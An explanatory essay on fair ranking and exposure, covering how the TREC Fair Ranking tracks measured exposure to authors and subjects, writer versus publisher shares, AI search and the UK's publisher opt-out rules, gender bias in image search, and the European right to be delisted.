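The digital library experiment showed that position affects clicks on papers even when the order is random, but to cite a paper, a reader must also find it useful, write a paper of their own and mention it there. *Overview of the TREC 2019 Fair Ranking Track* warns that reputation can also affect clicks, because when two papers have comparably relevant titles, searchers may choose the one whose author they recognise. If a system then treats clicks as evidence of relevance, well-known authors will seem to merit more exposure partly because they are well known.

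A song's writers have a stake in the composition, while the performer and record label have a stake in one recording of it. If a music app plays a cover instead of the original, the songwriter still benefits, but the original performer and label lose a listener. Suppose three equally relevant recordings compete for one place, and two of them are versions of the same song by different performers. Giving each recording a third of the exposure treats the three performers equally, but the songwriter with two versions gets twice as much exposure as the other songwriter. Session musicians who took a one-off fee may gain only a credit when the recording is played.

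### How the TREC tracks counted co-authors

TREC is a long-running series of evaluations in which research teams test search systems on the same data. In 2019 and 2020, its Fair Ranking tracks asked teams to order academic papers in a way that was useful to searchers and fair to different groups of authors. The organisers defined an author's exposure in a single list as follows:

Exposure(author) = the sum, over all the author's papers in the list, of the chance that a searcher reaches the paper

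The model assumes a searcher who reads from the top. In the 2019 version, the searcher stops after a relevant paper with probability 0.7, having found what they wanted. Otherwise, they go on to the next paper with probability 0.5. The chance of going from one paper to the next is 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15, if the first paper is relevant, and 0.5 if it isn't. In a list with a relevant paper, an irrelevant one and another relevant one, the exposures are 1, 0.15 and 0.075. Someone who wrote the first and third papers has an exposure of 1.075.

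The formula gives each co-author the paper's full exposure. If five people wrote the first-ranked paper, which has 1 unit of exposure, they get 5 units in total, though only one paper got any attention. Splitting the exposure equally would instead give each of them 0.2.

Whether each co-author should get full credit for a document's exposure or a share of it depends on what the exposure brings. Full credit suits a benefit like a citation, which five co-authors can all put on their CVs without any of them having less of it. Splitting makes more sense for royalties, because money that goes to one author can't also go to another. Neither method fits a field where most of the recognition goes to the first-listed author. The 2020 data included each author's position in the list, but the exposure formula didn't use it.

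The organisers of the 2019 track compared groups of authors, such as those working in advanced and developing economies. An author's relevance was the sum, over their papers, of the chance that a searcher would stop there satisfied. The unfairness to a group was

Gap(group) = Group's share of all authors' exposure − Group's share of all authors' relevance

The aggregation proof implies that if every paper's exposure is exactly proportional to its relevance, the gap between groups is zero whether co-authors each get full credit or split it. Otherwise, the choice between full and split credit can change which group appears to have received too little exposure.

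Suppose a system can show only one of three equally relevant papers at a time. A researcher in a developing economy wrote the first alone, five researchers in developing economies wrote the second, and a researcher in an advanced economy wrote the third alone. The system shows the second paper 60% of the time, the third 40% of the time, and the first never. If each co-author gets full credit for a paper's exposure, the developing-economy group has 3.0 of the 3.4 units of author exposure, or 88%. It is due 86%, because six of the seven authors belong to it, so it seems to have received slightly too much. If co-authors split the credit, the group has 60% of the exposure and is due 67%. Neither calculation shows that the first paper's author received no exposure.

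For 2020, the organisers replaced proportional shares with the target that Diaz and colleagues had proposed, in which relevant papers come first and share the top places evenly. *Overview of the TREC 2020 Fair Ranking Track* describes a score based on the distance between each group's total exposure and its target. Large teams can dominate this score. If two relevant papers from different groups, each with one author, always appear in the same order, the 2019 probabilities give them exposures of 1 and 0.15, while the target is 0.575 for both. Each group is off by 0.425, which gives a score of 0.60, where lower is better. If the first paper had ten authors, its group would be off by 4.25 and the score would be 4.27 for the same list. Dividing each paper's credit among its authors would keep the score at 0.60.

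The organisers left papers with more than 25 authors out of the group data in 2019, and papers with more than ten in 2020, because such papers "require special treatment". If a paper's authors came from both kinds of economy, its exposure counted towards both groups.

In 2019, a system that shuffled the papers did well on fairness but was the worst for searchers. The systems' fairness ranking also changed when the organisers grouped authors by citation record instead of by economy. In 2020, six teams submitted 28 sets of results. The best ones all used outside data and varied the order of papers from one search to the next. Both tracks measured fairness to authors only, so their results don't show whether journals got a fair share.

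### Four articles and one place

Whether to count writers or publishers can matter more than how to treat co-authors. Suppose a news site has one display slot and four equally relevant articles. Ana wrote two of them, and Ben and Chloe wrote one each. The Courier published Ana's articles and Ben's, and the Herald published Chloe's. The site can divide the slot's exposure equally among the articles, the writers or the publishers.

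| Equal shares for | Ana's two articles together | Ben's article | Chloe's article | Courier | Herald |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each article | 50% | 25% | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| Each writer | 33% | 33% | 33% | 67% | 33% |
| Each publisher | 33% | 17% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

(In the last row, the Courier's half is divided equally among its three articles.)

In this example, the three writers can't get equal exposure if the two publishers do. Chloe's article is the only one from the Herald, so her share of exposure is also the Herald's. That share would have to be a third for the writers to be equal and a half for the publishers to be equal. Changing the order of the articles between visits doesn't help, because the shares are already averages over many visits.

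This example is consistent with the proof that fairness to items makes the totals fair for everyone, because the proof assumes that a person's merit is the sum of the merit of their items. If each article has a merit of 1, then Ana's merit is 2, Ben's and Chloe's are 1 each, the Courier's is 3 and the Herald's is 1. Equal exposure for the articles then gives every writer and publisher 25% per unit of merit, so the totals are fair under that assumption. Someone who wants equal shares for writers rejects the assumption, because they think Ana deserves no more exposure than Ben even though she has twice as many articles. Someone who wants equal shares for publishers rejects it too, because they think the Courier deserves no more than the Herald.

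Adding up the merit of Ana's two articles seems reasonable if she investigated two separate stories, but less so if the second is a light rewrite of the first, for the same reasons that apply to a seller's copied listings.

More strangely, equal shares for publishers make a writer's exposure depend on their colleagues. If the Herald had published Ana's articles instead, Chloe's article would be one of three there, and her share would fall from 50% to 17%. Ben would be the Courier's only writer, and his share would rise from 17% to 50%, though neither his article nor Chloe's would have changed. A reader might still prefer this rule because it guarantees that both outlets get a hearing, but this would benefit readers and the outlets by reducing Ben's exposure.

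The conflict disappears if both publishers have the same number of writers. If Dan wrote a fifth article, for the Herald, each writer could get 25% and each publisher 50%. Real outlets vary widely in size, so a news site could hardly rely on this.

### When an AI system reads the page

All of this assumes that a person sees the article and might open it. In retrieval-augmented generation, a language model reads the documents, and the searcher may get an answer without opening any of them.

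In *Towards Fair RAG*, Kim and Diaz tested what happens when a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system chooses its documents fairly. They had to redefine merit because the reader was a language model. They counted a document as useful if the model did a task better with it than without it. They also replaced the usual attention curve. They assumed the model gave equal attention to the top five documents, and lower-ranked documents got none because the model didn't receive them.

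The cut-off makes exposure very unequal when the order is fixed. If eight documents are useful, a system that never varies its order gives five of them full exposure and the other three none. The fair target is five-eighths of full exposure for each.

Kim and Diaz tested nine systems on seven tasks, with each system pairing one of three search methods with one of three sizes of the language model Flan-T5. For each request, they drew 100 rankings using Plackett-Luce sampling and varied how random the order was. Quality generally fell slightly as fairness rose, but a little randomness often improved the results. In a writing task that drew on news articles, seven of the nine systems did better with slightly varied orders than with a fixed one. None did worse even at a middling level of fairness, though all did when the order was close to fully random.

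They suggest that this happens because language models are sensitive to where useful information appears in their input, and because documents with high search scores can contain distracting material. Changing the order may sometimes remove a distraction or bring in a useful document that the fixed order left out.

The results are encouraging because they suggest that fairness need not ruin the answers, but they provide little evidence about competition between publishers. The models were small and are now old, and the documents for each request came from one user's history on a platform, not from rival outlets across the web. Kim and Diaz also assume that exposure can bring citations to researchers and money to journalists. That is plausible when a person opens the page. When only a model reads it, the writer gains nothing unless somebody cites the page, visits it or pays for it. They point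 out that paying providers based on use could even reward those who supply irrelevant documents, if a system includes these documents for the sake of fairness.

### What happens to visits

Google's AI Overviews are summaries at the top of its search results, and its AI Mode gives longer answers. Google says AI Overviews has over 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode has over 1 billion, according to InternetUA's *Британія першою надала видавцям право вийти з ШІ-пошуку Google* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

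The best available figures on clicks come from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, which studied the browsing of 900 adults. 陳 (2026) reports in *英國要求Google提供AI Overviews獨立退出權限* that 15% of users clicked on an ordinary result when no AI Overview appeared, and 8% did when one appeared. Only 1% clicked on a source that the overview cited. At those rates, 1,000 searches would bring websites 150 clicks without overviews and at most 90 with them, a fall of at least 40%. Overviews may not account for all of that fall, because if Google shows them mainly for simple questions, fewer of those searches would have led to clicks anyway.

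Publishers and their allies give larger figures for lost traffic. Foxglove's *UK regulator says Google must give journalists opt-out from AI theft* (2026), a campaign group's press release, mentions falls of up to 79% for UK news publishers. The Daily Mail has reported a fall of about 50% since AI Overviews arrived, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Both figures come from parties to a dispute with Google, and "up to 79%" describes the worst case. The International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence* cites a survey of media leaders by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre. Around a fifth expected to lose more than 75% of their search traffic over the next few years, which shows their worry rather than any measured loss.

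When someone reads an AI answer instead of visiting the page, the publisher loses a chance to show an advertisement or sell a subscription, though some readers may remember the brand if the answer includes a link with the publisher's name on it. The writer loses a reader and may not even be mentioned.

### The UK's rules for AI search

On June 3, 2026, the UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), ordered Google to let publishers keep their content out of its AI search features and to attribute any content it does use with clear links. Publishers could already withdraw from Google Search altogether, but this was not a realistic option for most because Google handles more than 90% of general searches in the UK, as the CMA noted in January.

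The CMA's *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026) lets a publisher refuse two uses of its content. One is training, in which a company uses large amounts of text to build or adjust a model. The other is grounding, in which a system looks up pages to write or check a particular answer. Google may not punish a publisher for refusing by ranking the publisher's pages lower in ordinary results. Google had until December 3, 2026 to comply, with three more months to let publishers withhold individual pages.

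Google also has to tell publishers how often their content appears in AI features and how often people click through. Publishers need both figures because being shown no longer reliably brings visits. In *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's AI opt-out*, Abu-Fadel (2026) reported on November 10 that Google had provided figures for appearances but not yet for clicks. The head of one publishing company said that "everyone is holding off" on opting out until the click data arrived.

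Even with good data, an outlet that opts out alone may gain very little. On Pew's figures, 1,000 searches with an overview bring about 10 clicks on the overview's sources and 80 on ordinary results. An outlet that opts out loses its share of the 10 and doesn't recover the ordinary clicks lost to the overview, because Google can write much the same overview from other outlets' articles. If the Courier withdrew, Google could still answer from Chloe's article in the Herald. Opting out could work much better if most publishers did it together, since there might then be too little material for a good overview.

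The CMA hopes that the ability to refuse will give publishers more bargaining power over payment, and it has said it may take further measures to ensure "a fair exchange of value". But some publishers may already have given up the ability to refuse. Tobitt (2026), in *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out*, reported in July that under new deals with Google, publishers can't opt out of AI indexing.

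Several publishers wanted finer control, such as the right to appear in AI Overviews but not in AI Mode. The CMA found no convincing case for this yet, as it explains in *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026). Abu-Fadel quotes a representative of UK magazine publishers who complained that the choice is still all the features or none. The click figures will also combine all the features, so publishers won't be able to tell which ones send readers.

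The CMA counts as a publisher anyone who makes content available on the web. Ana can decide whether Google's AI features may use her own blog, but the Courier decides for the articles she writes for it. The Courier may want to withhold her articles to gain bargaining power, while she would rather have her work quoted everywhere. Once Google offers control over single pages, the Courier could withhold Ana's articles and leave Ben's available. The CMA expects that clear attribution will help publishers keep the value of their brands, but a link that names only the Courier would do little for Ana.

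Google's Preferred Sources feature has the same limitation. It lets people choose which publishers to see more prominently, and Google told publishers that use of the feature had grown sevenfold in 2026. A reader who admires Ana can choose the Courier, but that choice helps Ben just as much.

On June 17, the CMA added a requirement called Fair Ranking, which Google had six months to implement. It requires Google to rank unpaid results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, and it also applies to AI Overviews. The CMA's *Fair ranking CR final decision* again uses "publisher" for both businesses and individual creators. Although its name is close to that of the research field, the requirement as the CMA describes it doesn't entitle anyone to a share of exposure, and neither does the EU's rule on self-preferencing.

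*英国监管机构命令谷歌为发布商提供AI概览退出选项* (2026), from the Chinese trade outlet CBINEWS, says that the EU opened an antitrust investigation into the same features in 2025, partly because publishers had no way to opt out.

### Who gets paid when nobody visits

If AI answers replace visits to publishers' sites, payments from AI companies may have to replace some of the advertising income. In August 2025, the AI search company Perplexity announced Comet Plus, a subscription at $5 a month. According to Axios' *Perplexity says it will give publishers 80% cut* (2025), publishers would get 80% of the revenue, divided according to how much traffic each one's content drives. A publisher responsible for a tenth of the traffic would receive 40 cents a month per subscriber.

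This formula resembles a fairness criterion that measures merit by traffic, and it adds up the traffic article by article. If the four articles drove equal traffic, the Courier would get 75% of the money and the Herald 25%, but the formula doesn't determine how much Ana would get.

David Buttle, who works on standards for the use of publishers' content, told the Reuters Institute that news publishers should protect their work as well as the music industry does, to make it harder to use without paying. That would strengthen publishers against AI companies. Whether it would also help writers depends on how publishers divide the proceeds.

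Article 15(5) of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, reproduced in IPPT's *Article 15*, requires member states to ensure that writers get "an appropriate share" of what press publishers earn from the use of their publications, but it doesn't give a percentage. Article 16 of the same directive, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019), allows member states to give publishers a share of the compensation for a work when its author has transferred or licensed a right to them.

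Other systems leave the division to the publisher. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *The journalists share* (2024) contrasts the EU rule with Australia's News Media Bargaining Code, which doesn't provide for direct payments to the people who create the content. Under such a code, the Courier could receive a fair price for its three articles and pass none of it on to Ana and Ben.

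## People and groups that documents are about

Writers and publishers may want different things from an article, but both had some part in publishing it, while its subjects (the people, groups or places it is about) often had none. Subjects may not want anyone to see the article, and some never learn that it exists and so can't complain about where a search engine ranks it.

As with pictures of chief executives, the people with the most at stake may not appear in the item. Ekstrand and colleagues give the example of a doctor who looks up research on a condition and finds only studies of people unlike the patient. The patient may get worse treatment as a result.

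Fabris and colleagues distinguish distributional harm, which is the loss of a resource such as a job or attention, from representational harm. Representational harm is likely when people can't control how they are portrayed and others see a stereotyped, inadequate or offensive image of them. Exposure criteria are designed to address distributional harm. But the people a document is about may care more about being portrayed accurately than about getting attention, or may want no attention at all.

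### Pictures of people at work

In *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (2015), Kay, Matuszek and Munson compared the share of women in Google's pictures of workers with their share of the US workforce. They downloaded the top 100 image results for 96 occupations in July 2013, had three people label the gender of the workers in each image, and kept the 45 occupations with clear enough results. For an occupation in which half the workers were women, they estimated that about 45% of the pictures would show women, with an uncertainty range of 39% to 48%. They also found weaker evidence that the results exaggerated stereotypes.

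Some individual gaps were much larger. Women made up 11% of the people in the results for "CEO" but 27% of US chief executives, according to the University of Washington's *Who's a CEO?* (2015).

Counting the women in image search results doesn't show how the pictures portray them or how high they appear. Many of the female construction workers in the results were sexualised caricatures, and people rated pictures as less professional when the worker's gender was unusual for the job. Pew Research Center's *Gender and Jobs in Online Image Searches* (2018) found that women appeared lower than men in the results for many jobs.

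Later studies found similar gaps. *An Image of Society* (2021) estimated that women would be 42% of the people shown for an occupation that was half female, and that people of colour would be 16% where they made up 22% of workers. It found little improvement since the earlier study. *Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) compared Google images from August 2020 with official figures for 685 occupations. The averages work out at about 42% women in the images and 46% in the occupations.

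Because these studies agree, the evidence for a modest overall gap is fairly convincing. *Perceptions in Pixels* points out that researchers have mostly chosen the searches themselves, so the studies don't show how often people see skewed results in everyday use.

### What the pictures do to beliefs

Kay and colleagues also tested whether search results change what people believe. They asked participants to estimate the percentage of women in various occupations, waited two weeks, showed them results with an altered gender balance, and asked again. Each extra percentage point of women in the results raised the second estimate by about 0.07 points. At that rate, replacing a page of men with a page of women would raise the estimate by about 7 points, while correcting a page from 45% to 50% women would raise it by about a third of a point.

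Pictures in search results may influence people's beliefs more when a job is unfamiliar. A summary by the Institute for Public Relations describes experiments in which Vlasceanu and Amodio showed people fake search results for little-known professions. Participants who saw more balanced results were more likely to think that women did the job, and chose to hire more women. The hiring was hypothetical, but it suggests that a ranking could keep someone from getting a job even if it doesn't include a picture of them.

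Guilbeault and colleagues asked 423 people to search for either pictures or written descriptions of 22 occupations, or for unrelated things. Those who searched for pictures associated the occupations more strongly with one gender, by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Those who searched for text did not differ from those who searched for unrelated things. A photograph of a doctor usually shows the doctor's gender, which a written description can leave out.

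### The workforce or the whole population

Most of these comparisons use the current workforce as the standard. Using the whole population instead can change which group seems underrepresented. *Demographic Disparities in AI-Generated Versus Search-Engine-Sourced Images of Ophthalmologists* found that 64% of the eye doctors in search results were men, compared with 73% of those in the US workforce. Women were therefore overrepresented in the search results relative to the workforce, but underrepresented relative to the population.

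Matching the workforce gives searchers accurate information, including about how unequal a profession still is. If half the chief executives in the pictures were women, some viewers might conclude that women no longer face obstacles to the job. But past discrimination helped shape today's workforce, and repeating its proportions may discourage people from entering a profession. Kay and colleagues describe both options without choosing between them. They expect a page with equal numbers of men and women to seem less accurate at first, but think people's expectations could change over time.

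The purpose of the search should affect the choice. Someone who wants to know what the profession looks like needs the workforce proportions, while a school making a careers poster has good reason to show a wider range of people. For pictures of people exercising, which Ekstrand and colleagues also mention, the general population is a natural standard because anyone can exercise.

Even the workforce standard is debatable, because the share of women depends on which chief executives are counted. Women were 27% of US chief executives in the 2015 comparison, but they run only about 10% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. Results can also depend on the wording of the search. In a later University of Washington test, the results for "CEO" matched the official proportions, but those for "CEO United States" included fewer women. A search engine that corrects only the best-known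 examples may therefore look fairer in audits than it is.

Viewers seem to prefer images that match what they believe the real gender proportions to be. Richter, Krügel and Uhl (2026), in *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions*, surveyed 719 Americans. Each saw 11 AI-generated pictures of ten people in the same role, ranging from no women to ten, and judged which gender balance was appropriate. Their answers were close to their own estimates of the real proportions, though for chief executives and nurses they leaned slightly towards equality. Men and women showed the same pattern.

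This evidence is about generated images, and people may expect something different from a search. It also doesn't show what is fair to the people depicted, because viewers can be content with pictures that harm someone else. Two of the roles in the study were thieves and terrorists, and showing as many women as men in those roles would give women more exposure but would hardly benefit them.

Neither of these standards works for historical subjects. *Invisible in Search?* (2025) examined 4,381 Google images of Holocaust victims, collected through searches from 35 locations. One of its hypotheses was that a country's present-day gender equality would affect the proportion of women shown. If so, the portrayal of the victims, most of whom are no longer alive to object, would depend on where the searcher lived, when it should depend on who the victims were.

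### Why taking turns can fail subjects

Two photographers sell equally relevant pictures of chief executives, but one photographs only men and the other only women. A site could show half its visitors a page of the first photographer's pictures and the other half a page of the second's. Both photographers would get the same exposure, but no visitor would see both men and women on the page.

Suppose the right proportion of women is 30%. The site could achieve this on average by showing a page of women to 30% of visitors and a page of men to the other 70%. The first page is wrong by 70 percentage points and the second by 30, so the average error is:

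0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 30 = 42 percentage points

If every page instead showed three women and seven men, and the site varied their order, the women's total exposure could be the same and the error would be zero.

Amortized fairness makes sense for a photographer's income, because a sale on Tuesday can replace one lost on Monday. It makes less sense for stereotypes, because an employer who saw only men on Monday learns nothing from the page another employer saw on Tuesday. If beliefs shift in proportion to what people see, alternating between pages of men and pages of women leaves the average belief unchanged, but each employer acts on their own belief.

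Ekstrand and colleagues question whether a fair page later can make up for an unfair one now, but taking turns could still work for someone who repeats the search often enough to see both kinds of page.

### Subjects who want attention

Some subjects, such as candidates for office, mainly want people to notice them. *Campaigning through the lens of Google* (2025) examined searches before the 2023 Swiss federal elections and found that women made up about 39% of the people in image results for candidates. When voters searched specifically for women, they still saw as many men as women. The researchers considered the overall bias rather small.

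In 2021 and 2022, the TREC Fair Ranking Track tested this kind of fairness on Wikipedia. The searchers were volunteer editors looking for articles to improve, and the subjects were the people and places those articles were about. Ekstrand, McDonald and colleagues (2023) explain in *Overview of the TREC 2021 Fair Ranking Track* that they wanted articles about different groups to have a fair chance of being improved, so that Wikipedia would represent those groups well.

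The 2021 track set two tasks. In the first, a system produced one list of 1,000 articles for the coordinator of a WikiProject, a group of editors who look after a topic such as architecture or baseball. In the second, it produced 100 shorter lists, as if for different editors. Having articles take turns suits the second task, because an article about a village in Ghana may need only one editor to notice it, and little is lost if the other 99 see something else.

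The second task also used an unusual definition of merit. Among articles on the right topic, those that needed more work deserved more exposure, so a three-line article was supposed to rank above a polished one.

The organisers compared groups by the continent an article concerned and, for biographies, by the person's gender. They didn't tell the teams in advance that gender would count. To set a group's target share of exposure, they started from a simple average:

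Target = (Share of relevant articles + Share of population) / 2

If 20% of the relevant articles concerned Asia, which has 60% of the world's population, its target would be the average, 40%. Using only the share of relevant articles would reward systems for repeating Wikipedia's existing biases, while using only the share of population would ignore real differences in relevance. The organisers called the average a compromise. The target for pictures of an occupation could likewise be halfway between a group's share of the workforce and its share of the population.

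The exposure target can make a large difference to individual articles. The collection had about 335,000 articles about women and 1.44 million about men. The organisers set the population shares at 49.5% each for women and men, and 1% for everyone else. If a topic had the same mix as the whole collection, 19% of its biographies would be about women, but their target share of exposure would be 34%. The average biography of a woman would then be due about two and a quarter times as much exposure as the average biography of a man.

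The best system on the first task scored 0.83 out of 1 for fairness. The system with the most relevant results scored 0.66, and its ranking quality was only about 5% higher. Systems could therefore come much closer to the target with little loss of ranking quality for editors.

*Overview of the TREC 2022 Fair Ranking Track* describes an expanded list of nine categories. Some concerned the subject, such as a person's occupation or the century an event took place in. Others described the article itself, including its age, its readership, and the number of other languages it appeared in. One was the first letter of the title, because editors often work through articles alphabetically and reach the later ones less often. That is a good reason to vary the order, but it is hard to say which people benefit when articles with titles late in the alphabet get a fair share of exposure.

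Combining all the categories gave more than 11 million possible groups. No system on the first task scored above 0.53 for fairness that year. These scores are hard to interpret as fairness to people, because a system could lose points for neglecting either women or unpopular articles.

### From editors to a benefit

Showing an article to an editor helps its subject only if the editor improves the article, people read it, and the new material benefits the subject. The TREC tracks measured only exposure to editors.

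The economists Marit Hinnosaar, Toomas Hinnosaar, Michael Kummer and Olga Slivko tested the later steps in a field experiment. They added text and photos to Wikipedia articles, in several languages, about randomly chosen Spanish cities. Tourists' overnight stays in those cities rose by about 9% during the tourist season, mostly because of improvements to short, incomplete articles. This supports the organisers' decision to favour articles that needed work.

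A city's hotels and restaurants probably gained more than residents who dislike crowds. If the tourists would otherwise have gone to another Spanish city, that city lost visitors. The result is also weak evidence about biographies. A fuller article might bring a neglected scientist some recognition but also draw attention to a divorce.

### The right to be left out of a search

When exposure harms a subject, their attribution weight is negative, and a larger share of exposure harms them more. In the four-article example, if Chloe's piece were an unwelcome report on a private person, giving the three writers equal shares would raise its exposure from 25% to 33%. This would be fair to Chloe but would harm that person a third more.

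The problem is worst when someone searches for the person's name. Few other pages are likely to mention a private person, so the report may be by far the most relevant result. A criterion based on relevance would then give it the most exposure among the people most likely to know the person, such as neighbours and possible employers.

European law lets people ask search engines to remove such results. The right comes from the EU Court of Justice's May 2014 decision in *Google Spain*. A search for Mario Costeja González's name led to two newspaper notices from 1998 about an auction of property to recover his social security debts. Spain's data protection authority let the newspaper keep the notices online, because it had published them lawfully, but ordered Google to remove the links.

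The Court held that a search engine may have to remove a link from the results for a person's name even if the page is accurate and lawful. The person can object that the information is inadequate, irrelevant, no longer relevant or excessive, and doesn't have to prove that the link caused harm. Their rights generally outweigh the search engine's commercial interests and the public's interest in finding the page, but may not if the person has a role in public life. "Relevant" means something different here than in ranking research. If many searchers wanted to know about a neighbour's old debts, a page about them would be highly relevant in a ranking system, but the debts could still be irrelevant under the law.

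Delisting removes a page only from searches that include the person's name. The page stays online, and people can still find it with other searches. Suppose an article gets 1,000 visits from searches about a type of crime and 20 from searches for the name of someone it mentions. After delisting, the writer loses about 2% of those visits, while the person named avoids the 20 visits most likely to affect their life. If a fairness criterion adds up exposure over all searches, the writer's loss is small. If it applies to each search separately, the article loses all the exposure it was due in searches for the name.

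An amortized system could undo some of the protection by moving the article up in other searches to compensate. To prevent this, the system would have to exclude searches for the name when calculating both the article's relevance and its exposure.

### How courts balance the interests

Courts have considered what the person did and how much the public still needs to know. In 2018, the High Court in London decided claims by two businessmen with old convictions, NT1 and NT2. It refused to order Google to delist reports about NT1, who was still in business and had shown no remorse for a dishonesty offence. It ordered Google to delist reports about NT2, who had admitted his guilt and whose offence had little bearing on his current work. Neither claim depended on how many people found the reports useful.

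Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law since May 2018, gives people a right to erasure, except where the information is necessary for freedom of expression and information. In September 2019, the Court of Justice ruled in *Google v CNIL* that EU law doesn't require search engines to delist a page worldwide. They must delist it in the versions for all EU countries, and take steps to prevent or seriously discourage people in the EU from getting around the delisting.

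On the same day, the Court decided *GC and Others*, which partly concerned reports of criminal proceedings. It held that a search engine may keep some old reports in its results, but that once the person they concern complains, it must put pages about the current legal position first. If a court has acquitted someone, for example, news of the acquittal must come above the report of the arrest. This ranking rule protects the subject even if most searchers would rather read about the arrest, and a search engine that alternated the two reports in the top position would break it.

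In December 2022, in *TU and RE v Google*, the Court considered articles that two people said were false. It ruled that a search engine must delist a page if the person requesting removal provides enough evidence that a significant part of the information is manifestly inaccurate. That person doesn't have to win a case against the publisher first. The search engine doesn't have to ask the publisher for its side, so a writer can lose exposure without a chance to reply. The Court also required a separate assessment of thumbnail photographs in image results, because a photo can intrude on someone's privacy even without the accompanying article.

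For some subjects, protection can extend beyond search results to the document itself. In *Hurbain v. Belgium* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights upheld an order for the newspaper *Le Soir* to anonymise an article in its online archive. The article named a driver who had caused a fatal accident in 1994 and had since served his sentence. Readers could still read about the accident, but a search for the driver's name would no longer lead to the article.

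### Finding out who the subjects are

A ranking system can protect subjects only if it has data identifying them. Ekstrand and colleagues note that items often name their creators but less often describe their subjects in machine-readable form. An article may list one writer and mention thirty people, some only in passing.

Pictures have similar problems. Kay and colleagues dropped "firefighter" from their study partly because many images were dark silhouettes in uniform, and labellers often disagreed about gender. They dropped "hairdresser" because too many pictures also showed a client, and asking labellers which person was the hairdresser might have introduced the stereotypes they wanted to measure. Guilbeault and colleagues had three people label each face, and all three agreed on 91% of images. Their labels record perceived gender, which may differ from how the person identifies.

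The TREC organisers took their labels from Wikidata, a database that volunteers maintain. It had a gender for 99.98% of the people with Wikipedia biographies, but a country of citizenship for only about 73% of the people it covered. Stateless people have no citizenship to record, however strong their ties to a country. One entry gave a person's gender as "Taira no Kiyomori", the name of a medieval Japanese warlord. The organisers grouped trans men with other men, and acknowledged that this put people who were probably under-represented into the largest group.

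For text, a system can look for patterns in the language instead of identifying each subject. Fabris and colleagues score words by how strongly they are associated with women or men ("sister" gets 0.31 and "brother" −0.22). They use the scores to measure whether a search engine returns similarly stereotyped documents for stereotyped queries. This can reveal a bias across many results, but a system can't use it to determine that a particular article is about a particular woman.

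The TREC organisers accepted imperfect gender labels partly because mistakes matter less in statistics about large groups than in decisions about one person. To protect private people, a system would have to link names to individuals, tell apart people who share a name, and judge which facts might harm them. A database that could do this well would itself be a serious threat to privacy. Delisting doesn't need such a database because it relies on people to request it, but it doesn't help those who don't know that a page about them exists.

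## Which beneficiaries have a claim, and how an objective can name them

When an online bookshop moves a novel up its results, the author earns royalties and the publisher makes a profit. The printer may get an order for more copies, and a company that advertises on the novel's page reaches more shoppers. If the shop instead ranked the novel unfairly low, all four would lose something. Only the author and the publisher would have a plausible complaint against the shop, because it never owed the printer work or the advertiser viewers.

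Attribution weights don't capture this difference because they record only who gains. If the printer has a weight of 0.05, the merit formula assigns the printer 5% of the novel's relevance, as though the printer deserved that much exposure. This does no harm as long as every item gets exactly the exposure it merits. But when writers and publishers can't both have equal shares, someone has to decide whose interests count, and it would be strange to include the printer's.

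### What it means to have a claim

The philosopher John Broome based his influential theory of fairness on claims. Wintein and Heilmann (2024), in *How to be absolutely fair Part I*, explain that a claim is a duty that someone owes to a particular person, and that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. In their example, Romeo owes 20 to Abram and 60 to Benvolio but has only 40 left. Giving Abram 10 and Benvolio 30 would be fair, because each would get half of what Romeo owes him.

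On Broome's theory, giving Abram 5 and Benvolio 15 would be just as fair, because Benvolio would still get three times as much as Abram. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes Broome's view that people with equal claims can get perfectly fair treatment even if each receives "none at all". Broome does think people should get what others owe them, but not as a matter of fairness.

Criteria that compare ratios of exposure to merit have the same feature. If AI answers cut every publisher's visits by 40%, each publisher's share of the remaining visits stays the same, so the cut doesn't violate a proportional criterion. Whether the publishers can complain depends on the kind of claim they have. Abram has what Wintein and Heilmann call an absolute claim, because Romeo should pay him 20 no matter who else is waiting for money. But suppose two people create something worth 20, one working one day a week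 and the other three. A fair division gives them 5 and 15, and neither can complain about not getting all 20.

Claims to exposure look more like the second case, because no writer has a right to a fixed number of readers. But Wintein and Heilmann point out that the two partners together have an absolute claim to the full 20. Publishers could similarly argue that they jointly created the value of an AI answer, so the company providing it owes them something as a group. The company could reply that it contributed too, which would reduce the group's claim but not remove it.

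When a good can't be divided, such as the top place in a list, Broome recommends a lottery in which each person's chance matches the strength of their claim. A stochastic ranking is a lottery of this kind, repeated with every search. Critics object that it is almost impossible to calculate the right chances. A ranking system could base them on the relevance scores it already has for every item, but those scores are the right weights only if relevance is what gives someone a claim.

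### Reward, compensation, prior rights and fitness

Reward and fitness are two of the four principles of fair distribution that Ekstrand and colleagues take from the economist Hervé Moulin. The others are compensation and exogenous rights, which exist independently of the system.

The case for exposure as a reward for contribution fits marketplaces best. Sellers help build the site's audience because their listings attract shoppers, so a seller who brought in many shoppers can reasonably ask for a share of their attention. But relevance measures how useful a listing is to searchers, not how much the seller contributed. A site's thousandth phone charger may be as relevant as its first, even if just as many shoppers would have come without it. Relevance can also rise by luck, as when a volcano erupts and a ten-year-old article about it becomes highly relevant through no effort of the writer's.

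Compensation means giving extra exposure to people who face a disadvantage, as affirmative action does with jobs. It is easiest to justify when the disadvantage has distorted the relevance scores. If 3% of employers reject women out of prejudice, a candidate whom 80% of employers would otherwise find relevant may score only 0.77, and extra exposure restores what she lost. However, that exposure has to come from other candidates. A man with a score of 0.78 may lose places because of a prejudice he had no part in, though he has a weaker complaint if that prejudice put him ahead. But if the site applies the same correction to every woman, some will gain more than they lost to prejudice, and others less.

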